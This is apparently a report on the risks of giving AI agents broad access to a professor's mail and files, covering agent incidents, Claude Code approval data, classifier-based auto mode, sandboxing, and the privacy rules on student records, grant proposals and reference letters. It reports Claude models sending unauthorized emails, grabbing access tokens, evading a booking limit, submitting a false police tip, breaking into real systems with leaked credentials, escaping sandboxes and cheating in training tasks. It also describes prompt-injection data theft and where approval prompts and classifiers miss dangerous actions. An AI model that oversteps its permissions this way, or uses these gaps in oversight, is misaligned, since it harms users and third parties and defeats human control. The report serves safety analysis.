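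Users want agents to be quite persistent. An agent redrawing a plot should look for a data file that has moved, and would be of little use if it gave up at the first error message. But somebody chose to charge a fee or lock a server, so the model has to distinguish these obstacles from accidents like a missing file, even though both appear as failed commands.

Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, showed the same tendency in tasks closer to handling a professor's email. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic as finding that the model had, in rare instances, sent unauthorized emails to complete a task. It had also been aggressive in acquiring access tokens during internal use. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes a test in which the security company Aikido used OpenClaw to have the model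 make a booking at a simulated gym. The agent got around the limit on how early members could book in nine of ten runs, and in two runs it cancelled another member's reservation. Ten runs are too few to give a precise rate, but they are enough to show that the behavior was not a rare fluke.

Anthropic says the October cases had minimal real-world impact and that, as far as it knows, none involved customer data. It briefed the White House and notified each government agency concerned. It withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check its judgement. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a laboratory that studies AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

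### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. An automated test sent it to randomly chosen web pages, where it had to think up an example task and carry it out. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder, on a site that the Philadelphia police use to collect information. It submitted a tip through the page's form, saying it might have seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page did not describe any suspect. The model left the name and contact fields blank.

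Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. The company thinks Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, although it says its view may change with further analysis. On that reading, Claude mistook a real form for a practice exercise and did not work around a restriction.

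The tip did little damage because the site marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). This was due to luck rather than caution on Claude's part. A detective who believed the tip could have spent days on it, and the family might have heard there was a new witness.

Anthropic did not discover the submission until 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October according to press reports, or on 8 October according to Anthropic's own account. The police department called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". Anthropic keeps transcripts of its tests and has software that can search millions of them. Most people who use an agent have nothing comparable, so a professor whose agent submits a wrong form may find out only when somebody complains.

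After these discoveries, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also moved some evaluations offline and built software that blocked every described case in its own tests. A professor who wants an agent to handle his email cannot cut off its internet access. Clearer instructions about the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network use might have prevented some of the failures. But Anthropic accepts that people give agents vague tasks every day, and someone who wants help with a plot is unlikely to list what the agent must not do.

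Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends wording a limit as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a statement, such as "You do not have internet access". If the model turns out to have access, the instruction still applies, but the statement leaves unclear what the user wanted.

### Passwords within an agent's reach

An agent looking for a way around a restriction may find credentials, which include passwords, access tokens and the keys that programs use to log in. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In one, Mythos 5 used credentials leaked from an outside system to get into a security company's database. Anthropic had earlier seen Mythos Preview search for users' credentials.

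Newer models may be less likely to behave like this. Anthropic's later tests included tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox. Of the models tested, Mythos 5 was the most willing to leave its sandbox or act against outsiders. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape in controlled tests. This matters to ordinary users because Mythos 5.2 shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says is open to everyone, with extra safeguards against misuse.

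Many researchers have passwords in their files, such as the login for a telescope archive in a script or the password for a collaborator's server in an old email. Suppose the professor asks an agent to update a figure, and the newest data are on that server. An agent with full access can search his mailbox, find the password and log in, even though the collaborator may have meant it for a single use two years ago. The server would record the login as the professor's, and he might see only the updated figure.

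A sandbox has a boundary, so testers can see whether a model crosses it. An owner who grants full access sets no boundary between the files for a task and the passwords stored beside them, so the model has to infer that some of what it can open is off limits. It is safer to move passwords into a locked password manager and give the agent its own login on the computer, with access only to the project's files. The agent then can't open the passwords or the owner's other files, even if they would help it finish the task.

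### Why a test rate is not a daily rate

Testers build scenarios in which misuse of a password is possible and tempting, and most daily tasks are not like that. A model that misused one in 3% of test scenarios would therefore not necessarily do so in 3% of daily tasks. The daily rate is the chance that such a situation arises multiplied by the chance that the model then misbehaves.

Suppose one task in 200 creates a situation where the model might misuse something, and the professor's agents do 50 tasks a day on 250 days a year. They would encounter about 62 such situations a year. If the model misused something in 3% of them, that would happen about twice a year, and at 40% about 25 times. Nobody has measured the one-in-200 figure, and it would differ greatly between someone who edits text and someone who collects data from many servers.

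Claude Mythos Preview misbehaved at very different rates in tests and in monitored use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for the model, reports that the model took destructive actions in 18% to 25% of coding tests in which the testers had written the start of its response. In monitored use, it circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses. The comparison is rough because these are different kinds of misbehaviour. The second rate is also per response, and an agent can produce hundreds of responses in one job. At 0.01%, an agent that produces 1,000 responses a day would circumvent a restriction about once every ten days.

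Daily behaviour can also be worse than a test suggests. A model that suspects it is being tested might be more careful because it thinks somebody is watching, or less careful if it concludes that nothing around it is real.

The second possibility has already happened. According to the instructions for the exercises that Anthropic analysed in September, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic's checks before release had not shown misbehaviour this severe, and the company says that building tests that represent how a model behaves in use is an open research problem.

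### Which causes better models have reduced

An agent can do damage without an attacker if it loses an instruction, as Yue's apparently did, if it misreads the goal, as Haiku 4.5 did on the police site, or if it treats a restriction as an obstacle. These can look alike to the owner, since in each case the agent does something he did not want. To tell a misread goal from disregard for a limit, Anthropic's September analysis suggests giving the model more information and seeing whether it stops.

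Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. When Anthropic replayed the episode with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model attacked much less often, which suggests that it had largely misunderstood the job. Mythos 5 continued even when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Better instructions would have helped much more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

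The evidence of improvement is strongest for restrictions. Anthropic built a simulation of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A rate of 30% is still high, though the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to attack anything. The October cases arose in ordinary tasks, but Anthropic rates them as much less severe.

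Newer models have not always been more careful, however. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, which came out after Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, as an outlier for recklessness. A user who had learned to trust an older model could have upgraded to one that was more capable but less careful.

Training seems to be part of the cause. Models learn by attempting huge numbers of tasks and receiving a reward for success. If a model can complete a faulty task only by cheating, training rewards it for cheating. Anthropic checked its training tasks in spring 2026 and flagged more than 10% of them for problems, including cheating and broken set-ups. To test the effect, it trained a model on 80 faulty environments. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to complete its task, while the company's released models did not go as far. Cleaner training tasks should reduce the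 problem, although Anthropic doesn't claim that faulty tasks are the only cause.

It is harder to say whether models have become better at understanding goals. Opus 4.7's response to clues about authorization is encouraging, but it comes from a single scenario. The police tip came from a small model, and Anthropic has not published a comparison with larger or newer models on the same task. A more capable model would probably recognize that it shouldn't practice on a murder inquiry. It would still have to guess what a vague request means, and an agent with access to its owner's email, files and computer has a lot to guess about.

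There is even less evidence about lost instructions. A larger context window delays compaction, and a better model should write better summaries, but Anthropic's tests of recklessness do not measure either effect. People also tend to give more capable agents longer jobs, which fill the larger window again. The software that chooses what to condense and what to keep word for word partly determines whether an instruction survives, so an agent can still lose an instruction to wait after its owner switches to a better model.

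## Supervision in practice: approvals in Claude Code

An owner who reads each command before it runs can stop an agent that has lost an instruction or misread a request. The professor gave up a similar check when he moved from Cursor to Claude, because reviewing every edit slowed him down. Data from Claude Code suggest that many experienced users make the same choice, and that approval prompts catch much less than one would hope.

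### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions between people and agents from late 2025 and early 2026. To see how habits change, Anthropic looked at Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025. At that time, the program asked for permission before most actions unless the user changed the settings.

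| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with no manual approval at all | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Users who reached 750 sessions between September and the study's publication in February averaged at least about five a day. The professor's preference was common among these heavy users, though more than half of their sessions may still have included some manual approval.

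Anthropic thinks users supervise differently as they gain experience. At first they approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Later they let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, an owner doesn't have to approve every action as long as he can intervene when it matters.

The same figures could also mean that people take less care. An agent that runs without approvals has more chances to go wrong, and experienced users may give it harder tasks, so interruptions could rise even if people paid less attention. Many interruptions were for reasons other than catching mistakes. About 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 32% supplied a correction or missing technical context. If those shares hold for experienced users, they interrupted to correct Claude or add missing context in about 3% of turns. Approval and interruption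 rates don't measure how many harmful actions users missed.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a check from outside the company. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs, about 69% of them from Claude Code. Users interrupted Claude in only 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but they followed about 46% of prompts with a correction, a rejection or a report of a failure. They did this just as often when the agent had written nearly all the code.

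That is good evidence that people who stop supervising each step still look at the results. But their checks missed a lot. Code from sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the lines introduced 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as code people wrote themselves. A program with a security flaw usually runs normally, so someone who only tests whether it works will not notice the flaw.

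Checking work afterwards suits programming better than email, because the professor can have a bad plot redone but cannot take back an email that has reached an editor. He also cannot count on the agent to ask first. Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, but Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns.

To step in, the owner must also be able to stop the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 products, found five that users could not easily steer after sending a request. Summer Yue's agent kept deleting her mail while she watched and typed "stop".

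### Why people approve dangerous commands

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An approval rate that high does not prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were dangerous.

To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

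The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no data of their own to lose, so a professor might well be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its product. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more attentive. Even a professor who caught dangerous commands four times as often as the testers did would approve nearly half of them.

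Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole jobs. A plan is written in ordinary language and concerns something the user wants, while a prompt in the middle of a job may show a line of code that looks like the previous 40. This suggests asking the owner less often, and about decisions he can easily judge.

By June 2026, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or told Claude not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Without an automatic reviewer, these users would often have had no review of Claude's actions.

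### Auto mode and its errors

Auto mode leaves most approvals to a second model, the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files, and edit files inside the project folder, without this check. For most other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue it into a bad decision. It also does not receive the material the agent has read, so a hostile email never reaches it directly.

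A fast filter first checks each action and blocks any doubtful ones. The classifier then reasons more carefully about those actions and allows most of them. Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions.

| Error | Test set | Fast filter alone | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks a harmless action | 10,000 real actions from staff sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Allows an action that exceeds the user's request | 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
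| Allows a data leak | 1,000 artificial attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Blocking a harmless action causes little disruption because Claude receives the refusal and usually finds another way. The program prompts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If an agent takes 500 harmless actions a day, the full check blocks about two of them. The fast filter alone would block more than 40, and many users would probably switch it off.

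The harm from allowing a dangerous action depends on what it destroys or reveals, which could be nothing or a year of simulations. The 17% figure comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A professor's request to tidy his inbox could easily lead to this mistake, because he may or may not mean that the agent can delete messages.

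The August results are more favourable. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands that the paid testers had faced. It stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped six that it allowed. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for different work. In a separate pilot, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial cases, and Anthropic's changes cut the classifier's miss rate from 12% to 7%.

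Auto mode is therefore a clear improvement for someone who has stopped reading prompts. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who still reads every one carefully, and it still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes personally.

A classifier that relies on the user's wishes also has trouble when someone has misled the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked the employee to run it. The prompt listed routine steps but also told Claude to read a file of cloud passwords and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. Because the employee had entered the instruction, a model had nothing unusual to detect. A professor who runs a prompt from a colleague's email could make the same mistake.

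### What sandboxing did to the number of prompts

Limits on what the agent could open and where it could connect would have stopped that leak. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. A user who previously saw 100 prompts would see 16, and would have more reason to read them because a larger share would concern something outside the sandbox.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) says a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. An agent that can reach the whole internet can send out any key it finds, and one that can change any file can alter the system to get itself network access.

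Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files, write inside the project folder, and use the network only with permission. A password file elsewhere on the disk may therefore still be readable. Data can also leak through allowed connections. Claude Cowork had to be able to contact Anthropic's servers, and outside researchers showed that hidden instructions in a file could make it upload a user's files over this connection to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic has since restricted the connection to the user's own session.

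Even so, a boundary that the operating system enforces is as reliable at the end of a long day as at the start, while a person clicking "approve" may not be.

### Trust that grows because nothing has gone wrong

Willison (2025) worries that people will keep relaxing their precautions until there is a serious accident. He draws on an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, which applies the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the "normalization of deviance" to AI. This occurs when an organisation ignores a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and the lapse becomes normal practice. It is one explanation for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rehberger thinks AI companies are doing the same when they let unreliable models take consequential actions and drop human checks because "it worked last time".

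Willison (2026) observes in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast* that hundreds of thousands of people set up OpenClaw even though it was difficult to install and insecure. They wanted a personal assistant badly enough to overlook the risk. In a transcript on Personal Learnings, he predicts that AI will have its own "challenger disaster".

The prediction has no date, so it is hard to test, and every quiet year is consistent with it. Repeated success is also some evidence of safety, at least for ordinary tasks. But the warning describes fairly well how the professor came to stop checking each edit.

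If people catch only about one dangerous command in seven, a user who stops reading prompts loses little protection, and may gain some if a classifier takes over. Willison's warning is therefore more persuasive about some kinds of relaxation than others. Having fewer prompts inside a sandbox may be sensible. Letting an agent send mail or use saved passwords on the grounds that it has never misused its existing access is much more dangerous, because those permissions increase the damage a single mistake can do.

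Knowing about the problem does not seem to prevent it. According to a summary on Personal Learnings, Willison admitted in May 2026 that he no longer reviewed every line his agents wrote, even for software in real use.

### A narrower arrangement for a professor

The professor could keep most of the benefit with limits that do not depend on his attention.

| Limit | Benefit lost | Harm prevented |
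|---|---|---|
| A separate login on the computer for the agent | Some set-up time, and he has to copy over files it needs | The agent cannot open his other files or use websites where he is signed in |
| Permission to read mail but not change it | The agent cannot label, file or delete messages | A misunderstanding cannot empty the inbox |
| Drafts but no sending | He has to check and send each reply, and nothing goes out while he sleeps | The agent cannot send a false or confidential message in his name |
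| One project folder | The agent cannot find useful material elsewhere | An error or leak of files affects one project |
| No stored passwords | He has to log in to journals, archives and servers himself | The agent cannot pay, submit a paper or enter a collaborator's server as him |
| Backups that the agent cannot reach | Storage space and a little set-up | A deletion or bad edit is no longer permanent |

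Removing the agent's permission to send email is safer than relying on an approval prompt, and it probably gives the most protection for the least inconvenience. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June and found that Claude sometimes used an automatic reviewer without telling the user. In one case Claude created an email draft without asking, although the setting was "Needs approval". The draft was harmless, but sending an unwanted email could do harm. If the mail permission is strictly read-only, the agent can still save drafts as text files in the project folder for the professor to paste into his mail program.

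A professor can judge a letter to a referee more easily than a computer command, but checking drafts could still become automatic after the first few hundred. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. It also suggests planting wrong proposals that the software blocks before they can take effect. A professor could more simply check whether he has changed any drafts in the past month. If he hasn't, either the agent is excellent or he has stopped reading the drafts.

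The password limit is a bigger obstacle for an astrophysicist than for most people, because large simulations run on remote servers. If the administrators agree, he can give the agent its own server account that can read the data but write only to a temporary directory. Claude Cowork similarly keeps the user's passwords outside the agent's working area and gives the agent a temporary token, which the user can cancel without changing their own login. Cowork also lets users make a folder read-only or prevent deletions in it, which would suit raw data that nobody should edit.

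Reading mail is still the largest risk in this arrangement. The AI company receives whatever the agent reads, and a hostile message can still mislead the agent, as EchoLeak showed. The professor can reduce this risk by using two separate sessions, one where the agent reads mail and writes drafts without access to the open internet, and another where it works on the project without access to his mail. He then has to copy the referee's comments from one session to the other, which is less convenient.

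Suppose full access would save him ten hours a week. If the limits mean he spends ten minutes a day checking drafts and another ten moving files and logging in, he loses 100 minutes in a five-day week and still saves more than eight hours. These numbers are only an illustration, but the limits would have to take up several times as much time to remove most of the advantage.

### What security agencies recommend

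Official advice is stricter than this arrangement. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six cyber security and intelligence agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The guidance tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It gives an email assistant that can write to any inbox as an example of excessive permission.

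The agencies wrote this for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, so it does not apply directly to a professor's personal arrangement. But in August, after an AI assistant removed another customer from a gym's waiting list, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals much the same advice. It told them to avoid giving agents broad access and to keep a person reviewing, approving and monitoring what agents do.

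| | Full access | The narrower arrangement | Official advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Nearly everything | Only what the project and drafts need | The minimum for the task |
| Sensitive material | The whole mailbox and all files | The mailbox, but no sending | None |
| Human approval | Unknown, but he no longer checked each edit | Every outgoing message | At least for high-impact actions |

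The narrower arrangement follows the advice on permissions but still breaks the rule on sensitive material, since almost any professor's mailbox contains some. To follow that rule, he would have to keep agents out of his mailbox or forward only harmless messages. That seems too strict for every private mailbox, because the benefit may justify a small risk. Security agencies also have more reason to worry about breaches than about slower research. But they are right that letting an agent read a mailbox is not low-risk just because it cannot send anything.

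Advice to require approval is more convincing when it applies only to certain actions. Asking individuals to review and approve an agent's actions could lead to a long series of prompts that they stop reading. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to require approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, which fits the evidence better. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the six agencies gave similar advice and also recommended isolation and gradual deployment.

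NIST, the US standards agency, has a project on identity and authorization for AI agents, which is relevant to whether an agent should have its own login. Anthropic thinks agents may eventually have some identity of their own while also acting for a user.

The six agencies also warn against checking permissions only at the start. In one of their scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to avoid friction and never reviews it. An attacker later uses that access to change contracts and approve payments. A professor is likely to add permissions one at a time, whenever a limit gets in his way. He could set each new permission to expire when the project ends, so he has to decide again whether the agent needs it.

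## Other people's confidential information in a professor's mailbox

Each permission the professor gives the agent also exposes the people who write to him. He told the IAS meeting that losing his own privacy did not matter, but a senior academic's mailbox contains much that other people regard as private. Students explain why they missed a deadline, applicants send transcripts, referees send frank letters, and collaborators send results they have not shown anyone else. Few of them would have guessed in January 2026 that an AI agent might read what they sent.

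Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, says in its guidance on agents that an email account holds personal data about many people besides its owner. Its British equivalent, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes "invisible processing" in *Data protection and privacy risks* as using people's information without their knowledge, which also prevents them from exercising their rights over it.

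### Where the text goes

Suppose the professor asks an agent what he has promised to do this week. The agent searches his recent mail and opens a dozen messages, including a reference letter and a note about a grant panel. He mentioned neither, but the text of both now travels further:

1. The agent's software sends the messages to the company that runs the model.
2. The company keeps a copy for a period that depends on the product and the contract.
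3. The agent may save notes about what it read and use them in later tasks.
4. It may pass details to other services, for instance by searching the web for an applicant's name.

The AEPD describes requests like the one in step 4 as partial outputs that the user may never see. A user who checks only the final answer would not know that the agent had sent a name to a search engine.

*IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), by France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs (CIANum), examines step 3. It distinguishes an agent's context, which disappears when a task ends, from its memory, which persists. A user who deletes a sensitive file from a shared folder may find it hard to confirm that the agent's memory retains nothing from it. The context can also outlast the task, as when Claude keeps fetched mail with a conversation.

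CIANum warns that an agent may use stored information in later tasks without saying so. If the professor's agent has read a rival's unpublished paper, it could suggest that paper's main idea when he asks for help with his own project. He might believe that the idea came from him or the model.

### Training, storage and the type of contract

As long as an AI company keeps a readable copy of a confidential letter, an intruder could steal it or a court could order the company to hand it over. This is a more ordinary danger than training, which people often worry about most. A company cannot simply delete a letter from a model trained on it, but the model is unlikely to repeat a single letter word for word, because models mostly memorise text they have seen many times.

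AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the maker of Cursor, have different terms for individuals and organisations. Organisations can usually get a promise that the company will not train on their data, and can negotiate how long it keeps the data. On a personal account, training often depends on a setting, so two professors who pay for the same product may have quite different protection. The terms also change, so today's terms would not show what the professor agreed to in January.

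Universities rely on this difference. Rutgers tells its staff that the companies behind the AI tools it licenses will not train models on staff data. Wharton's *Agentic AI Guidelines*, from the University of Pennsylvania's business school, require a contract that bars training on university data and say that agents should not retain student records. The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance* tells staff to avoid using personal AI accounts for university data.

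Nobody outside the meeting knows which type of account the professor had. He paid for the accounts himself, which suggests they were personal. If so, the IAS could not have demanded deletion, and the company would have had no obvious reason to tell the IAS about a breach. He also used products from three companies, so he would have had to check three sets of terms and settings.

### A student's grades

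The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) is the main US law on student records. It applies to schools and universities that receive money from programs run by the Department of Education. They generally need a student's written consent before disclosing personal information from education records, which include grades.

FERPA's regulations define disclosure to include permitting access to a record. They were not written with AI agents in mind, but the definition fits an agent that reads the mailbox unasked, because the professor permits access when he connects the agent to it, even if he uploads nothing.

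FERPA still lets a university share student records with an outside company by treating it as a school official, if the company does work that staff would otherwise do and the university directly controls how it uses the records. An AI company can meet these conditions under a suitable university contract, but a professor's personal subscription almost certainly would not, because the university has no control over it.

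FERPA probably does not bind the IAS as it binds a university, because the IAS has no students and research grants from agencies other than the Department of Education do not bring an institution under the law. The professor could still hold protected records. If he supervises a student or helps with admissions at a university, he is handling that university's records. If a university sends him a transcript with the student's consent, he generally cannot pass it on without further consent. But if a student emails him her own grades, FERPA does not restrict what he does with them, even though she may care just as much about keeping them private.

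### A grant proposal under review

The rules are strictest for grant proposals. An astrophysicist is most likely to review for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American astronomy. NSF's *Notice to Research Community* (2023) prohibits reviewers from uploading "any content from proposals, review information and related records" to AI tools that the agency has not approved. Taylor (2023) reported in *NSF Restricts Use of AI in Grant Proposal Reviews* that NSF had not yet approved any. Reviewers sign a confidentiality pledge, and NSF treats a prohibited upload as a violation of it.

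The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has a similar rule. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) forbids reviewers from sharing an application's content or original ideas with online AI tools, or using AI to analyse applications and write critiques. NIH (2026) reminded researchers of the ban on AI in critiques.

Neither agency mentions an agent that reads a mailbox unasked, but it would be a poor defence for a reviewer to say that he never uploaded anything. He chose to connect the agent and knew what kind of mail he received. NSF counts the release of proposal content as a breach of confidentiality and is concerned about unauthorised disclosure "through generative AI or otherwise". The ICO similarly says that organisations remain responsible for how their agents use personal information.

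A good contract with the AI company would not help, because NSF considers anything a reviewer puts into a tool outside NSF's firewall to be entering the public domain. That exaggerates what happens to text on a company's private servers, but it makes clear that NSF, not the reviewer, decides which tools are safe enough. If the reviewer ran a model on his own computer, no outside company would receive the text, which would remove most of the reason for the rule. He would still need NSF's approval for the tool, and NIH would still forbid him to use it for a critique.

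Agencies often keep proposals on their own websites, so the mailbox may contain only messages about them. Those messages can still be confidential, because NSF's rule also covers panel summaries and comments from its staff. An agent with full access could also open copies of proposals in the downloads folder, or reach the agency's site through the professor's signed-in browser.

The University of Rochester's *Notice to research community* (2023) strongly recommends following the same restriction for other funders unless the reviewer has explicit written permission. This is sensible for someone who reviews for several agencies and foundations, since he is unlikely to remember which of them allow AI.

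### A journal manuscript

Journals' rules differ, so a referee has to check the policy of each journal that sends him a paper. Editors normally expect referees to keep manuscripts confidential, and a referee who wants a colleague's help usually asks the editor first. He should likewise ask before an AI company receives the paper. A policy that mentions only "uploading" has the same gap as NSF's, and the same answer seems right.

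In astrophysics, manuscripts are often less secret than proposals because many authors post their papers publicly before a journal publishes them. NSF allows reviewers to share public information with AI tools, and it would be hard to object to an agent reading a paper that anyone can download. The referee's name and report are more sensitive, because many referees are anonymous to the authors. An author's agent could read both if a careless editor forwarded the wrong message.

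Researchers with an unposted manuscript have more to lose. A competitor who learns of their result a month early could publish first, and the researchers would find it nearly impossible to prove where the leak came from. Syracuse University's *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* allow staff to put unpublished findings only into approved tools. But the policy protects the university's own data, which might not include a visiting author's manuscript in a professor's inbox.

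### A reference letter

Referees usually write reference letters frankly on the understanding that applicants will not see them, and applicants trust the institution not to spread assessments they may never have read. FERPA lets students waive the right to see such letters, and many do because readers tend to trust confidential letters more.

No general US rule on AI covers recommendation letters. Their confidentiality depends on the promise made to the referee and the policies of the institution that requested them. Syracuse classifies admissions data and personnel files as confidential, so an employee there may not put a letter from either into an unapproved tool. The professor may not have been subject to such a rule, or may not have known about it.

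The agent can also leak a letter's contents through its own work, without an attacker or any misuse by the AI company. Suppose the professor asks for a kind reply to a rejected applicant who wants to know how to improve. The agent finds a reference letter that calls her careless with data, so it drafts a reply advising her to be more careful with data. She may work out who criticized her, since only one of her referees had supervised her data analysis. The professor could easily approve the draft, because it is polite and accurate and he does not remember every letter.

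### What universities advise

American universities give fairly consistent advice about agents and email. The University of Missouri System's *Responsible Use of AI Tools* tells staff to avoid connecting AI tools to institutional email without review and approval. Stanford's *Responsible Agentic AI* recommends blocking an agent from sending email or changing calendars unless it needs to and has approval. George Washington University warns about public AI tools that can see what is in a browser, and has not approved them for student data or unpublished research.

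Two universities come closest to addressing agents that read mail unasked. The University of Vermont tells staff to assume that an agent may reach any data available to their account unless something technically prevents it. The University of Kansas' *AI Agents* warns that some agents keep running in the background and may keep reading university data without supervision. These are better starting points than a ban on uploading because they cover everything an agent can open, including data its owner never deliberately gave it.

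Such guidance mainly protects institutions, which worry about fines, lawsuits and lost data. Approval from a university's IT office means that somebody has checked the contract, but the applicant or the referee may not have agreed. Professors can also easily ignore the guidance, since they can connect a personal account in minutes.

The IAS may have its own policy, but neither retelling of Kipping's account mentions one. Neighbouring Princeton University expects people to be familiar with its information security policy, a general duty that would apply to an agent as much as to any other software. But the university is a separate institution, so its rules would not determine what is allowed at the IAS.

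### What data protection authorities advise

European authorities start from the principle of data minimisation, which allows an organisation to use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Giving an agent full access is hard to reconcile with this principle. The ICO says organisations should not give an agent information "just because it might be useful in the future", but one of the main attractions of connecting a whole mailbox is that the owner does not have to work out in advance which messages will matter.

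Some of the people the ICO consulted objected that an agent with too little data would be much less useful. Context does help, and the principle allows an agent to read a referee's email when the task is to answer the referee, but not to read ten years of reference letters on the chance that one will be relevant.

Broad access is riskier than it looks because an agent can infer things that no message states. It could combine a student's request for an extension, a calendar entry and a falling grade, and conclude that she is ill. European law gives health data extra protection, and the ICO warns that an agent may infer such data even when its task has nothing to do with health. A human reader could draw the same conclusion, but would rarely search thousands of messages to reach it or save the result in a file.

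CIANum also discusses automated decisions about people. EU law restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects, and a decision still counts as the software's alone if a person merely signs off on it. The professor said that AI helped him screen applicants but did not decide. By this standard, that would be true only if he seriously considered each case himself.

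These European rules probably do not cover most of a New Jersey professor's mail, although they would bind many of his colleagues abroad. Some of the statements are also tentative. In ICO's *Next steps*, the British authority describes its report as early thinking, not guidance. Its head called agentic AI a future concern after the Dutch authority warned against tools such as OpenClaw, according to MLex's *Agentic AI a future problem, says UK data protection commissioner*. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) told its staff that Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had also issued a statement on the risks of OpenClaw and similar agents.

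The Dutch and Hong Kong authorities were right not to wait. The professor had already connected his mailbox in January, and an agent had deleted Summer Yue's mail by the end of February. The ICO acknowledges in its report that the risks are starting to appear in current systems. WiredGov's *New ICO ‘Tech Futures’ report on agentic AI* summarises one of the report's future scenarios, in which harm comes from agents that work as intended but read large amounts of personal data. The professor's arrangement already fits that description, even if nothing ever went wrong with it.

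### Whittaker's objection and the best reply

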